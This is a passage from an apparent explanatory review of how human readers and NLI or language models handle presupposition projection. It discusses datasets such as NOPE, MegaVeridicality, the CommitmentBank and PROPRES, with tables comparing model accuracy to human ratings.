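Many of the sentences with clause-embedding verbs had no presupposition to cancel, because the group includes non-factive verbs such as "think" and "say". The group's figure of 62.7 percent therefore doesn't mean that context cancelled most of the presuppositions. One premise is "Airline officials, flight attendants and frequent travelers say Brown's case is hardly unique", and the hypothesis is that Brown's case is hardly unique. Readers often accepted such hypotheses after the plain premise, presumably because they trusted the people quoted. Negating "say" removes that reason. Parrish and colleagues had expected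 projection to be rarer in this group, both because it includes non-factive verbs and because even "know" varies a great deal with context. They included the non-factive verbs because no clear line separates them from factive ones, but combining all the verbs makes the group's average almost impossible to interpret.

The opposite change, where readers accepted the hypothesis only after the negated premise, was most common with implicative verbs and comparatives. Parrish and colleagues looked through such items and found several kinds of inference. In one comparative premise, the type of ecosystem is a stronger predictor than sequence quality. Readers didn't conclude that sequence quality is a predictor, presumably because a weaker predictor may be no predictor at all. For "manage", the likely reason is that failure is better evidence of difficulty than success is. "Max didn't manage to sit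 up" suggests more strongly than "Max managed to sit up" that sitting up would take effort. An inference that is stronger under negation is not a normal case of projection, so a tester should analyse these items separately.

### What RoBERTa and DeBERTa did

Parrish and colleagues trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa on MultiNLI and three other NLI datasets, then tested them on NOPE without further training. They trained RoBERTa five times from different random starting points, but DeBERTa only once because of the cost. Both models scored at least 90 percent on MultiNLI's development pairs. The models are now outdated, so their results are mainly useful for showing what kind of error to look for.

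| Readers' labels | RoBERTa, plain | RoBERTa, negated | DeBERTa, plain | DeBERTa, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment for both versions | 89.9% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 88.6% |
| Entailment only for the plain version | 80.6% | 32.7% | 81.8% | 32.1% |
| Entailment only for the negated version | 35.1% | 68.4% | 38.9% | 68.9% |

Both models were right about 89 percent of the time when readers kept the presupposition under negation, which made entailment the correct answer. They were right only about 32 percent of the time when readers dropped it, roughly what random choice among three labels would give. On all the items that readers found neutral, with or without negation, the models scored about 39 percent.

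The models may have relied on word overlap between premise and hypothesis. The 200 altered hypotheses, such as the one about three sides of town, test for this. Readers rejected most of these near-copies, although some of the changes were hard to spot. One rater gave a score of 100 to a hypothesis that had changed "John Doe and Jim Miller" to "Jim Doe and John Miller". RoBERTa and DeBERTa scored lower on the near-copies than on the main corpus, but the gap was small, so Parrish and colleagues concluded that the models did not rely mainly on word overlap.

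Near-copies can't show whether a model projects too much, however, because they change the hypothesis but not the trigger or the context. A model that draws every presupposition regardless of context could still reject the third side of town by comparing the details carefully. It would pass this test but fail every item where the context cancels the presupposition.

### How a constant answer compares

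Because readers usually accept the presupposition, a model that always answers "entailment" scores well on NOPE. If 100 negated change-of-state items were split as in the table of readers' judgments, 73 would be unchanged, 21 lost and 6 gained. RoBERTa's expected number of correct answers in each group is the number of items times its accuracy on negated items of that kind.

| Group | Items | Constant answer, correct | RoBERTa, correct |
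|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, treated as entailment | 73 | 73 | 73 × 0.892 = 65.1 |
| Lost under negation | 21 | 0 | 21 × 0.327 = 6.9 |
| Gained under negation | 6 | 6 | 6 × 0.684 = 4.1 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 76.1 |

The constant answer scores 79 and RoBERTa about 76, although the constant answer doesn't depend on the text at all.

This calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that RoBERTa's accuracies, which Parrish and colleagues report for all ten triggers together, also hold for change-of-state verbs. They may not, because a large share of the lost inferences come from clause-embedding verbs.

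The second assumption is that readers chose entailment for both versions of all 73 unchanged items, but some of these items were probably neutral both times. Each neutral item lowers the constant answer's score by a full point and RoBERTa's by only about half a point, because RoBERTa's accuracy on those items falls from 89.2 percent to about 39. If six of the 73 were neutral, both would score about 73. If ten were neutral, the constant answer would score 69 and RoBERTa 71. RoBERTa may therefore have been slightly better or slightly worse than the constant answer on plain accuracy.

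A fairer score gives equal weight to items that readers accept and items that they don't. The constant answer gets all of the first group right and none of the second, an average of 50 percent. On the same assumptions as the table, RoBERTa gets 88 percent of the first group right and 33 percent of the second, an average of 60 percent. RoBERTa does therefore extract some useful information from the text, which is not apparent from its overall accuracy.

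### Two explanations for the failures

Parrish and colleagues suggest two reasons for the models' low scores on items where readers drop the inference. The models may be insensitive to negation, as an earlier study found for other models, or they may fail to draw the right conclusion when the context cancels a presupposition.

The accuracies show that "not" affected both models' labels at least some of the time. If it never affected a model's labels, the model would give both versions of an item the same label. Where readers' labels differ between the versions, it could be right about at most one, so its accuracies on the plain and negated versions couldn't add up to more than 100 percent. On the items where readers lost the inference, RoBERTa's add up to 113.3 percent and DeBERTa's to 113.9. Each model must therefore have labelled both versions correctly for at least 13 percent of these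 items. It can't have done so for more than about a third of them, since that was its accuracy on the negated versions, so "not" could still have had no effect on its labels much of the time.

The evidence for the context explanation is hard to assess because the items lose their inferences for different reasons. If NOPE had equal numbers of each trigger, clause-embedding verbs would supply 41 percent of the lost inferences. With "say" or "think", the verb alone is enough to show that the negated sentence leaves open whether the embedded clause is true, so a model doesn't need any context. In other items, such as the one about Brother S bursting into tears, the doubt comes from the meaning of the phrase. Only some of the items test whether a model can recognise a cancelled presupposition, and nobody has published the model's accuracy on those alone.

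Three further sets of data would help to separate the explanations:

- **Negation controls on the same sentences.** As in IMPPRES, these would show whether a model has overlooked "not".
- **Results by verb.** A model that fails on "don't say" and "don't think" has a problem that context can't explain. One that succeeds there and fails only on "know" and on verbs like "stop" is more likely to be missing cancellation.
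- **Judgments with and without the two context sentences.** Readers and models should both judge the negated sentence alone and in its passage. If readers accept the presupposition only when the sentence stands alone, the context is what cancels it. A model that accepts it both times isn't using the context as they do.

NOPE can supply the sentences for all three, but the last one needs new human ratings because the published ratings are for whole passages. Azin and colleagues have compared ratings with and without a line of background, but they did so for if-sentences. A model may also have both problems.

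### Later models on NOPE

Tests of prompted language models have not settled the question either. Atwell, Simons and Alikhani (2025), in *Measuring Bias and Agreement in Large Language Model Presupposition Judgments*, tested six open-weight models on NOPE: three versions of Llama, plus Mistral, Mixtral and Phi 4. The prompt gave the premise and asked whether the hypothesis was "true", "false" or "unclear". The researchers ran each model with and without the context sentences, and with and without three worked examples.

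The answers were scored by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the items with that label and rarely uses the label wrongly. Macro F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and isn't comparable with the accuracies of RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The scores ranged from 0.30 for Llama 3.2 with the basic prompt to 0.52 for Mixtral with worked examples and context.

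Adding the context to the basic prompt improved the scores of four of the six models. When the prompt also had worked examples, adding the context improved the scores of only two. The readers based their labels on whole passages, so a model that used context as they did should have improved in both cases. But most of the changes were small, and in most passages the context probably makes no difference to the presupposition.

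Atwell and colleagues found that several models got their best scores on clause-embedding verbs and did badly on clefts, the opposite of RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Much of this contrast may come from the use of macro F1. A model that always answers "true" gets an F1 of zero for the other two labels, so its macro F1 can't exceed one third, even if nearly every answer is right. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 both scored exactly 0.3171 on clefts. A model that always answered "true" would get that score, with 91 percent accuracy, if readers had labelled 91 percent of the cleft items as entailment, which is plausible. Clause-embedding verbs have a more even mix of labels, which makes a higher macro F1 possible.

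The thresholds cause another difficulty for prompted models. A reader's rating had to be above about 93.5 to count as entailment, but the prompt doesn't specify how likely a statement must be for the answer to be "true". If a model assigns a presupposition a probability of 90 percent and answers "true", it gets the item wrong even when the readers also gave it 90. This affected the classifiers less, because Parrish and colleagues fitted the thresholds to pairs from MultiNLI, the dataset the classifiers were trained on. Asking prompted models for a number from 0 to 100 would allow a direct comparison with the raw ratings.

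Other researchers have combined NOPE with IMPPRES and reported a single result, so readers can't tell how models do on real text alone. In *PUB*, Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024) drew 1,800 items from the two datasets for one task in a larger benchmark, and had three people answer 100 of them. The people's answers agreed with the official labels at 0.57, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. The people's answers agreed with those of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 at only 0.27.

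In *Let's CONFER*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) retested RoBERTa and DeBERTa models trained for NLI only on MultiNLI. On the combined IMPPRES and NOPE data, RoBERTa's "entailment" answers were right 41 percent of the time and DeBERTa's 60 percent. IMPPRES has about ten times as many pairs as NOPE, including thousands of deliberately neutral and contradictory ones, so these figures are probably a poor measure of performance on NOPE.

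None of these studies reports a model's accuracy on negated items where readers drop the presupposition, the items on which RoBERTa and DeBERTa did poorly. Testing current models on those items would take little work, but a good score might partly reflect memorization. The main corpus of Parrish and colleagues has been on Hugging Face for more than a year in a file marked as training data, so newer models may have been trained on its passages and labels. New passages with new ratings would avoid that problem.

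## Clause-embedding verbs such as know, realize and think

In NOPE, negation made readers stop drawing the inference far more often with clause-embedding verbs than with any other trigger. These verbs are the hardest case for a test because the grammar of the sentence doesn't show whether the inference follows. "Nora knew that the office was locked" and "Nora thought that the office was locked" both contain the hypothesis "The office was locked" word for word, and whether it follows depends only on the verb.

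### The same complement under six verbs

The table gives the labels a tester would expect for the hypothesis "The office was locked".

| Verb | "Nora ... that the office was locked" | "Nora didn't ... that the office was locked" | Status of the complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "know" | entailment | entailment | presupposed |
| "realize" | entailment | entailment | presupposed |
| "prove" | entailment | neutral | merely entailed |
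| "say" | neutral | neutral | neither |
| "think" | neutral | neutral | neither |
| "pretend" | contradiction | neutral | neither |

If Nora proved that the office was locked, then it was locked, but if she didn't prove it, it may or may not have been. The label for the plain sentence with "pretend" is the least certain. Linguists usually classify "pretend" only as a verb that doesn't entail its complement, which would make the label neutral. But when White, Rudinger and colleagues (2018) collected judgments on "Someone pretended that something happened" in *Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models*, people mostly concluded that it hadn't happened.

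A model can do well on this table with simple rules. If it always answers "entailment", it gets 5 of the 12 cells right, and if it answers "entailment" to plain premises and "neutral" to negated ones, it gets 7. A model that learns one label per verb and ignores "didn't" can get 10, missing one cell for "prove" and one for "pretend". A test that contrasts only "know" with "think" would give that model a perfect score. "Prove" is the most useful control in the table because its label changes with the negation.

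The table assumes that the subject is someone other than the speaker. "I don't think that the office is locked" normally means that the speaker thinks it isn't, so the right label is contradiction. The table also assumes a complement with "that". As White and colleagues point out, "Jo didn't remember that Bo left" implies that Bo left, but "Bo didn't remember to leave" implies that he didn't.

### Whether factive verbs form a class

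The linguists Paul and Carol Kiparsky introduced the idea of factive verbs in 1970. In their view, a speaker who uses "know" takes the truth of the complement for granted, because readers still infer it when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. Readers don't draw this inference in either case when the verb is "think". The Kiparskys also allowed for verbs such as "acknowledge", "remember" and "announce", which speakers can use with or without presupposing the complement.

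Many later linguists also required that the plain sentence entail the complement. The two definitions classify "make clear" differently. "Did Joan make clear that the groom is unreliable?" suggests that he is unreliable, but a speaker can say that Joan made this clear and then add, without contradiction, that she was wrong.

Lauri Karttunen pointed out an exception as early as 1971. "If I regret later that I lied" presupposes that the speaker lied, but "If I realize later that I lied" does not, although both verbs seem to presuppose their complements under negation. The inference can also fail under negation, as it does in the general's remark about Mullah Omar. Similarly, a real sentence that begins "Mrs London is not aware that there have ever been signs" doesn't commit the writer to the claim that there were signs.

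In *Are there factive predicates?* (2022), Degen and Tonhauser tested whether either definition picks out a class of verbs. They used the 20 verbs and 20 clauses from their work on prior beliefs. Linguists usually call five of the verbs factive ("know", "discover", "reveal", "see" and "be annoyed") and six nonfactive ("think", "say", "pretend", "suggest", "be right" and "demonstrate"). The other nine, including "admit", "inform" and "prove", fall between the two groups. They ran each of three tests twice, once with a slider and once with yes-or-no answers.

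| Test | Example | Question to participants | People analysed (slider, yes/no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | "Did Sandra discover that Julian dances salsa?" | Is the speaker certain that he does? | 266, 436 |
| Inference | "Melissa knows that Danny ate the last cupcake", given as true | Does it follow that he ate it? | 259, 375 |
| Contradiction | "Melissa knows that Danny ate the last cupcake, but he didn't" | Is this contradictory? | 263, 353 |

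In the projection test, the ratings rose gradually from "pretend" at the bottom to "be annoyed" at the top, with no gap separating factive from nonfactive verbs. On a slider from 0 to 1, "discover" averaged 0.78 and "see" 0.81. "Acknowledge", "hear" and "inform", which are not considered factive, scored at least as high as "discover" and "reveal". Even "think" and "pretend" scored above ordinary questions such as "Is Zack coming to the meeting tomorrow?" A yes-or-no version of the test ranked the verbs in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.983), so the slider did not create the pattern.

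The factive verbs projected more on average, but a statistical model with a separate value for each verb predicted the ratings better than one that used only the factive label, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

The other two tests measured whether the plain sentence entails the complement. Degen and Tonhauser counted a verb as entailing its complement only if people rated it no differently from clear-cut controls, such as the inference from "Frederick managed to solve the problem" to "Frederick solved the problem". With the slider, only "be right" and "prove" passed the inference test. With yes-or-no answers, "know", "see", "discover" and "confirm" also passed. No verb passed the contradiction test in either version. So under the two-part definition, either no verb is factive or the class includes "be right", which was among the least projective of the 20 verbs.

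The entailment results are less convincing than the projection results. One control in the contradiction test was "Madison laughed loudly and she didn't laugh", and few sentences are as plainly contradictory. A charitable reader can also take "knows" to mean "feels sure", as in the remark that everyone knew stress caused ulcers until two doctors proved otherwise. The yes-or-no experiments also excluded many participants, including 247 of 600 in the contradiction test.

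The projection test used questions rather than negation, but Degen and Tonhauser also found no dividing line in two collections of negated sentences, MegaVeridicality and a dataset by Ross and Pavlick.

### The reply that each inference is all-or-nothing

Grove and White, in *Factivity, presupposition projection, and the role of discrete knowledge in gradient inference* (2025), replied that average ratings can vary gradually even when each judgment is all-or-nothing. Their comparison is "My uncle is running the race", which can mean that he is competing or that he is organising it. If people rate from 1 to 10 how likely he is to be a good manager, half might answer about 2 and half about 8. The average would be about 5, although neither meaning would lead a reader to answer 5. Verbs like "confirm" could work similarly, with each reader either taking the complement for granted or not.

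The two views predict different individual ratings. Suppose that a verb projects with a strength of 0.5 and that a reader would otherwise give the complement a probability of 0.2. If projection is a matter of degree, ratings should cluster around 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If it is all-or-nothing, half the ratings should be near 1 and half near 0.2, which also gives an average of 0.6.

Grove and White built statistical models of both views and fitted them to ratings that Degen and Tonhauser had published in 2021. They then collected three more datasets, one from a replication and two using modified methods. The all-or-nothing models fitted better on all four datasets.

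Degen and Tonhauser had anticipated this kind of reply. They objected that sorting ratings into clusters shows little without a theory of what the clusters represent, and that giving each verb a factive and a nonfactive sense wouldn't explain ratings that form three or four clusters. Grove and White answer the first objection with models that specify what a reader does on each occasion.

However, the models do not restore a sharp division between verbs. According to *Exploring additional dimensions*, a page on Grove's website, "know" and "discover" had a high probability of a factive reading and "think" and "say" a low one, while "confirm" and "prove" were in between, with a lot of uncertainty. Verbs can differ in how often they project even if each inference is all-or-nothing.

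The best evidence that some factive class exists comes from a separate study by Kane, Gantt and White (2021). *Intensional Gaps* grouped verbs by the inferences people draw from them, choosing the grouping that best predicted which sentence structures each verb allows. According to Grove and White, this produced 15 classes, several of them factive. But the clearly factive classes consist mostly of verbs of emotion, such as "love" and "hate". "Know", the most famous factive verb, and "realize" ended up in classes with weaker inferences.

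On either view, the expected label should come from human ratings of each verb, but the disagreement matters more for scoring. If 60 percent of readers take a complement for granted and the rest don't, a prompted model that rates the complement as 0.6 likely to be true every time may match the average without matching any individual reader.

### MegaVeridicality: one frame, hundreds of verbs

Aaron White and Kyle Rawlins created MegaVeridicality in 2018 to compare verbs while minimizing the influence of the rest of the sentence. A typical item is "Someone didn't know that a particular thing happened", followed by the question "Did that thing happen?" Ten people answer each question with "yes", "maybe or maybe not" or "no". The original set covers 375 verbs in active sentences and 169 in passive ones such as "Someone wasn't told that a particular thing happened". White and colleagues added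 infinitives, as in "Someone didn't manage to do a particular thing", which brought the total to 3,938 sentences, half of them negated.

Degen and Tonhauser analysed the ratings of 517 verbs, coding "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0 and "no" as −1. For 97 verbs, including "know", every answer to the plain sentence was "yes". Their ratings in embedded sentences varied widely:

| Verb | Average projection rating |
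|---|---|
| "bother" | 0.97 |
| "inform" | 0.70 |
| "know" | 0.63 |
| "grumble" | 0.50 |
| "confirm" | 0.30 |

These averages combine simple negated sentences with questions that have a negated if-clause, such as "If somebody didn't know that a particular thing happened, did that thing happen?", so they don't measure the effect of negation alone. White and Rawlins noted that a majority rule would classify 199 verbs as factive and 292 as nonfactive, but that the data showed no clear boundary between the two groups.

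Since nobody has prior beliefs about "a particular thing", differences between the ratings should come mainly from the verbs. But the sentences, like those in IMPPRES, are unnatural and have no context that could cancel a presupposition.

### The CommitmentBank: real passages

The CommitmentBank (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) is a corpus of 1,200 passages from the Wall Street Journal, British fiction and recorded American telephone conversations. Each passage has up to two sentences of context, followed by a sentence with a clause-embedding verb under negation, in a question, in an if-clause or under a modal. At least eight people rated each passage for how certain the speaker was about the complement, from −3 (certain it is false) through 0 (not certain either way) to +3 (certain it is true). The negative half of the scale matters because speakers often use these verbs to reject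 a claim.

The main analysis covers 982 passages and 45 verbs. Factive verbs mostly had ratings near the top, with "forget" highest at 2.43, but no clear gap separated them from nonfactive verbs. "Know" and "realize" were rated lower than expected for factive verbs, and "tell" was rated higher than expected for a nonfactive verb.

The researchers also measured how well different facts about a passage predicted its ratings, using a statistic that is 0 when a fact predicts nothing and 1 when it predicts the ratings perfectly.

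| Fact about the passage | Fit |
|---|---|
| Which verb it is | 0.228 |
| Whether the verb is factive | 0.126 |
| Whether the subject is "I", "you" or someone else | 0.124 |
| Negation, question, if-clause or modal | 0.091 |
| Tense of the verb | 0.078 |
| Genre | 0.062 |

The subject of the sentence was about as informative as the factive label. Two examples with "know" show why. In the first, a speaker says "I don't know that you could require everyone" to do some kind of service for a year or two, and all eight raters chose −2. The speaker is politely disagreeing, but a model that applied the rule for "know" would reach the opposite conclusion. In the second, someone hears that a man who had used steroids ballooned when he stopped working out, and replies "I didn't know it did that". Five raters chose 0, four chose a positive number and three chose a negative one.

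Raters were divided in this way on about two thirds of the passages, with some taking the speaker to be committed to the complement and others not. Readers could seldom tell from the context sentences alone whether the speaker was committed. When other people rated 558 of the complements after reading only the context, 74 percent of the averages were between −1 and 1, and these ratings hardly predicted the ratings of the full passages (a fit of 0.036).

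The CommitmentBank's uneven mix of verbs is a weakness for testing models. "Think" accounts for 378 of the 982 passages and "know" for 122, while "realize" has 29 and several verbs have only one. A model's overall score therefore depends heavily on how it handles "think".

### What the classifiers of 2018–2021 got wrong

White and colleagues tested three neural networks trained to predict event factuality (how certain it is that an event in a sentence happened). One read sentences word by word, one followed their grammatical structure, and one did both. Even the best combination of their predictions did more than 10 points worse on MegaVeridicality than the individual networks did on three standard factuality datasets. The table shows some of the combination's largest errors. Positive scores mean that the event happened.

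| Sentence | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| "Someone faked that something happened" | −3.15 | 0.86 |
| "Someone was misinformed that something happened" | −2.62 | 1.37 |
| "Someone pretended that something happened" | −2.11 | 0.86 |
| "Someone lied that something happened" | −1.99 | 0.78 |
| "Someone didn't hesitate to do something" | 1.86 | −0.92 |

These errors reflect the networks' tendency to predict that an event happened if the sentence had no "not" and that it didn't if there was one. This tendency leads to the wrong answer for a projected presupposition, where a negated sentence has a positive conclusion, although "didn't know" is not among the 20 worst errors that White and colleagues list.

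They also hid the verb from the networks. Only the network that followed grammatical structure did significantly worse, and the three together did about as well as when the verb was visible. Much of the networks' apparent knowledge of verbs therefore came from the surrounding grammar.

Ross and Pavlick (2019), in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, tested BERT on 1,500 sentence pairs with 137 verbs, taking sentences from MultiNLI and negating them. For example, "The GAO has not indicated that it is unwilling to compromise" is paired with the claim that the GAO is unwilling to compromise. BERT's answers varied with the verb, the form of the complement and the negation, and they broadly followed linguistic theory. But people tended to accept the complement as true whatever the verb, and BERT did so even more. Its errors came from giving the verb too little weight, not from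 missing the negation. This tendency raises a model's score on "didn't know" and lowers it on "didn't say".

The human ratings in this dataset also support the expected answer for "know" less strongly than the usual label implies. Degen and Tonhauser report that, on a scale from −2 to 2, "know" averaged 1.5 in plain sentences and 0.8 in negated ones. Under negation, "realize" averaged 1.1, "acknowledge" 0.5 and "admit" 0.3. Small differences mean little with only three raters per sentence, but the drop for "know" is large.

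Jiang and de Marneffe tested models on the CommitmentBank in two 2019 papers. In the first, they found that two existing factuality systems, including the type White and colleagues had tested, did poorly. In the second, they converted the passages into NLI pairs, using the complement as the hypothesis, and a classifier based on BERT reached an F1 score of 85 percent. Its remaining errors varied with the context, since it still did not capture all the reasoning readers use to work out what a speaker means. The mix of verbs may also have raised the score, because a model that has learned how people usually rate "I don't think" can get many CommitmentBank items right without using the context.

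Later work supports that suspicion. *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (2021) tested BERT on the CommitmentBank, Ross and Pavlick's pairs and MegaVeridicality. On all three, BERT failed on items whose answers differed from those of similar-looking items. MegaVeridicality's items have no context, so context can't explain the errors there. For example, people took "A particular person was misled to do a particular thing" to mean that the person did it (2.7), while BERT predicted the opposite (−1.21). "Mislead" supports that conclusion in only some constructions, and BERT had not seen the verb in the same construction during training. BERT did correctly handle the kinds of sentence that the earlier networks had got wrong, because this time the training data included the pattern for those verbs.

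BERT could therefore learn from examples how a particular verb behaves in a particular construction. There is much weaker evidence that it could handle a verb and construction it had not seen together, or detect when a speaker was using a familiar verb in an unusual way. A tester can check this by keeping some verbs out of the training data and reporting the model's scores on them separately.

### "Thinks" in 41 language models

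Newer language models need no training on such verbs, but recent studies seldom report results for each verb separately. Atwell and colleagues, for instance, grouped "know" and "think" together when they reported scores on NOPE.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, did isolate a verb, though not to study projection. They ran 41 open-weight models from five families on a false-belief task, in which a character may be wrong about where something is. In one story, David leaves some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while David watches or while he is away. The story ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the ..." or "David looks for the wine in the ...", and the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two places. In an earlier study, 613 people had each completed one of the 192 passages.

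The best models chose the right place 74.5 percent of the time, and people did so about 83 percent of the time. After a correction for multiple tests, 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move.

The verb "thinks" made both people and models more likely to choose the original location, whether or not the character had seen the object move. The size of the human effect was at the 49th percentile of the models' effects, and larger models tended to show a stronger effect. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" weakly implies that the belief is false, since a speaker who agreed could have said "knows". Models could have learned this from text in which "thinks" often introduces doubtful or mistaken beliefs.

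This is evidence about "think" in plain sentences. If readers take "Nora thought that the office was locked" as a hint that it wasn't, some may label the hypothesis a contradiction, and a model that does the same isn't necessarily wrong. This conclusion is tentative because "thinks" reports a belief while "looks for" describes an action, so the two differ in more than factivity.

The study has much less bearing on projection. Trott and colleagues did not test "knows", and none of the endings is negated. Readers are also told where the wine is and have to work out what David believes, whereas readers in a projection test have only a sentence about David's mind and have to work out where the wine is. A model could be good at either task and bad at the other.

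The tester could easily adapt the same material by removing the sentences about moving the wine, having Marta say "David doesn't know that the wine is in the fridge", and asking where the wine is. Versions with "doesn't think" and "hasn't proved" would show whether the answer depends on the verb. The tester could also have Marta first say that she has no idea where the wine is, to check whether the model can drop the inference when a reader should.

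## Repeating the test in questions, conditionals and modal sentences

A model can pass a negation test without handling projection. Readers of "Theo didn't stop smoking" usually conclude that Theo still smokes, and anyone who still smokes has smoked before. A model that treats "didn't stop" as "continued" will therefore accept "Theo used to smoke" without using presupposition. This shortcut doesn't work for "Did Theo stop smoking?", which leaves open whether he smokes now. Repeating each item in a question, an if-clause and a modal sentence shows whether the model's success depends on the word "not".

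### Habits tied to "not"

According to *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, BERT trained on the CommitmentBank learned to predict that the complement is false after phrases like "I don't think". The speaker uses such a phrase in 58 percent of the negated passages in the paper, and it normally means that the speaker thinks the opposite of the complement. BERT's prediction was right on most of these passages.

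BERT also predicted negative scores in other environments. One speaker asks, "are you saying you don't think anything should be done in the short term?" On the corpus's scale from −3 to +3, readers rated the complement at 0, since the speaker is only asking, but BERT predicted −1.73. In another passage, a writer does not believe it is boastful to say that very few of certain things needed amendment. Readers were fairly sure that few had needed it (2.3), but BERT predicted −1.94, although "do not believe" applies to the boasting, not the amendments. Testing only negated passages would have missed most of these errors.

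### One item in five forms

The table shows the item about Theo in all five forms, with the labels expected if the presupposition projects. The last column is the control.

| Form | Premise | "Theo used to smoke" | "Theo stopped smoking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Theo stopped smoking" | entailment | entailment |
| Negation | "Theo didn't stop smoking" | entailment | contradiction |
| Question | "Did Theo stop smoking?" | entailment | neutral |
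| If-clause | "If Theo stopped smoking, Nora is pleased" | entailment | neutral |
| Modal | "Maybe Theo stopped smoking" | entailment | neutral |

Small wording changes can alter these labels. "Didn't Theo stop smoking?" suggests that the speaker thinks he did, so the test should use a plain positive question. Tag questions are worse. When someone in the CommitmentBank said "I think it went to Lockheed, didn't it?", readers took the speaker to be leaning towards yes, with a rating of 1.09.

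The main clause of the if-sentence should not hint at the hypothesis or carry a presupposition that bears on it. In "If Theo stopped smoking, he is saving money on cigarettes", a reader could guess the hypothesis from the main clause. Azin and colleagues studied presuppositions that arise in the main clause, as with the diver's wetsuit, and these raise a separate problem. The verb form also matters, because "If Theo had stopped smoking, Nora would be pleased" suggests that he didn't stop, which changes the control label from neutral to contradiction.

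The modal sentence has to stay in the past tense. "Theo might stop smoking" is about the future and presupposes that he smokes now, so it doesn't test quite the same presupposition.

### Whether the environments differ for readers

The labels for the presupposition are the same in every row of the table, but readers may not treat the four environments alike. Karttunen argued that "realize" and "discover", unlike "regret", can leave open whether their complements are true in if-clauses, in questions such as "Did you realize that you had not told the truth?", and after "it is possible that". He argued that they do not leave this open in negated sentences such as "John didn't realize that he had not told the truth". Linguists call verbs like "realize" semifactive.

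In *Projective variability of (semi)factive verbs in family of sentence contexts*, Sieker and Solstad tested this claim in German, using the party scenario and certainty slider of Tonhauser and colleagues. Their 105 raters judged remarks such as "Maybe Marius revealed that Kim defrauded the tax office". Three of their verbs were factive (the German for "know", "regret" and "reveal") and three were semifactive ("notice", "discover" and "find out"). Each verb appeared in 15 situations and all four environments.

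The environment strongly affected the ratings, but in much the same way for both groups of verbs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the factive verbs averaged 0.85 overall and the semifactive verbs 0.86. "Reveal", supposedly factive, was the weakest of the six verbs in every environment.

Karttunen's examples may have exaggerated the contrast because they differ in more than the environment. The negated sentence is about John in the past, while the if-sentence ("If I realize later that I have not told the truth") is about the speaker's future. A speaker who already took it for granted that they had not told the truth could not realize it later. Sieker and Solstad kept the subject and tense constant, as the table does in its sentences about Theo.

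Other evidence is mixed. Smith and Hall found that readers took the complement of "know" to be true more readily under negation than in an if-clause. Sieker and Solstad also found differences between environments, but their ratings don't fully match those of Smith and Hall. They also note that the ratings in MegaVeridicality do fit Karttunen's claim. Testers have no agreed ranking of the environments to build into the labels, so they need human ratings for each combination of trigger and environment.

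Sieker and Solstad also looked for a common cause. In a second task, a speaker says "Pia found out that David has British ancestors", is asked "Are you sure?" and answers "Yes, I am sure that David has British ancestors". Raters who accept this answer are treating David's ancestry as open to debate. Verb complements that were less open to debate projected more strongly in all four environments. With only six verbs of interest, one unusual verb such as "reveal" could account for much of the pattern.

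### What readers made of IMPPRES

Asami and Sugawara aimed to provide human ratings for several environments. Earlier datasets either had no human baseline or, like NOPE, covered only negation. In their first experiment, they collected human labels for 900 pairs from IMPPRES, whose original labels Jeretič and colleagues had generated from templates.

Readers accepted the expected presupposition of plain change-of-state sentences only 66.3 percent of the time. A model that answered like a randomly chosen reader would therefore have scored about 66 percent against the official labels, and a model with a perfect score would have disagreed with about a third of the human judgments. This makes BERT's unreliable results on these verbs in 2020 weaker evidence of a failure than they seemed at the time.

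The low rate also changes how to interpret the embedded versions. Suppose that 66.3 percent of readers accept "The cat used to be captive" after "The cat escaped", and 60 percent accept it after "The cat didn't escape". Negation then reduced acceptance by at most about a tenth, even though a label set by theory would count 40 percent of readers as wrong. Most of that 40 percent shortfall was already present with the plain sentence. Testers should report the plain rate beside every embedded rate.

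An average of 66.3 percent could mean that readers accept each hypothesis about two thirds of the time, or that they accept two thirds of the hypotheses and always reject the rest. In the first case the pairs are usable, but each needs a distribution of labels rather than a single label. In the second case the rejected pairs are faulty, and the tester should rewrite them. One such pair infers that Gary is unemployed from the fact that he gets a job. IMPPRES probably contains both kinds of pair, since readers can reasonably disagree about whether someone already out of sight can be hidden, but not about whether Gary is employed.

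### PROPRES

For their second experiment, Asami and Sugawara built a dataset called PROPRES (short for "projectivity of presupposition"). It has about 12,000 pairs and combines six types of trigger with five environments: plain, negated, question, if-clause and modal. The triggers include "again", manner adverbs such as "quietly", aspectual verbs and factive verbs. One example, "The boy did not stop shedding tears", presupposes that he had shed tears before.

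People labelled 600 of the target pairs, and most of these pairs received about 57 labels each. With that many labels per pair, chance rarely decides the majority unless readers are almost evenly divided. Six triggers and five environments make 30 combinations, so an even split would give each combination 20 pairs.

Human projection rates ranged from 55.1 to 99.8 percent, depending on the trigger and the environment. Labels set by theory match nearly all human judgments at the top of that range. At the bottom, a model that projects every presupposition would score 100 percent against those labels, even though its answers would differ from almost half of the human judgments.

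### DeBERTa and readers under negation

DeBERTa was the best of the models that Asami and Sugawara tested, but it did not reproduce the variation in human answers. The table shows this for two triggers under negation. The figures are percentages of "entailment" answers, and the last row is a simple average of the two rows above it.

| Trigger under negation | Readers | DeBERTa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
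| Manner adverbs | 58.3 | 8.5 | −49.8 |
| "Again" | 75.8 | 95.0 | +19.2 |
| Average | 67.1 | 51.8 | −15.3 |

The average makes the model look much closer to readers than it is on manner adverbs, because the two errors partly cancel out.

"Theo didn't leave quietly" usually suggests that Theo left and made some noise about it, but it can also be true if he never left. The 58.3 percent figure is about what one would expect if readers are torn between these two readings. DeBERTa hardly ever accepted the first, possibly because classifiers often learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. A breakdown of the model's other answers, 91.5 percent of the total, would help to test this explanation. A high share of contradictions would support it, while a high share of neutral answers would suggest that the model allows for the second reading.

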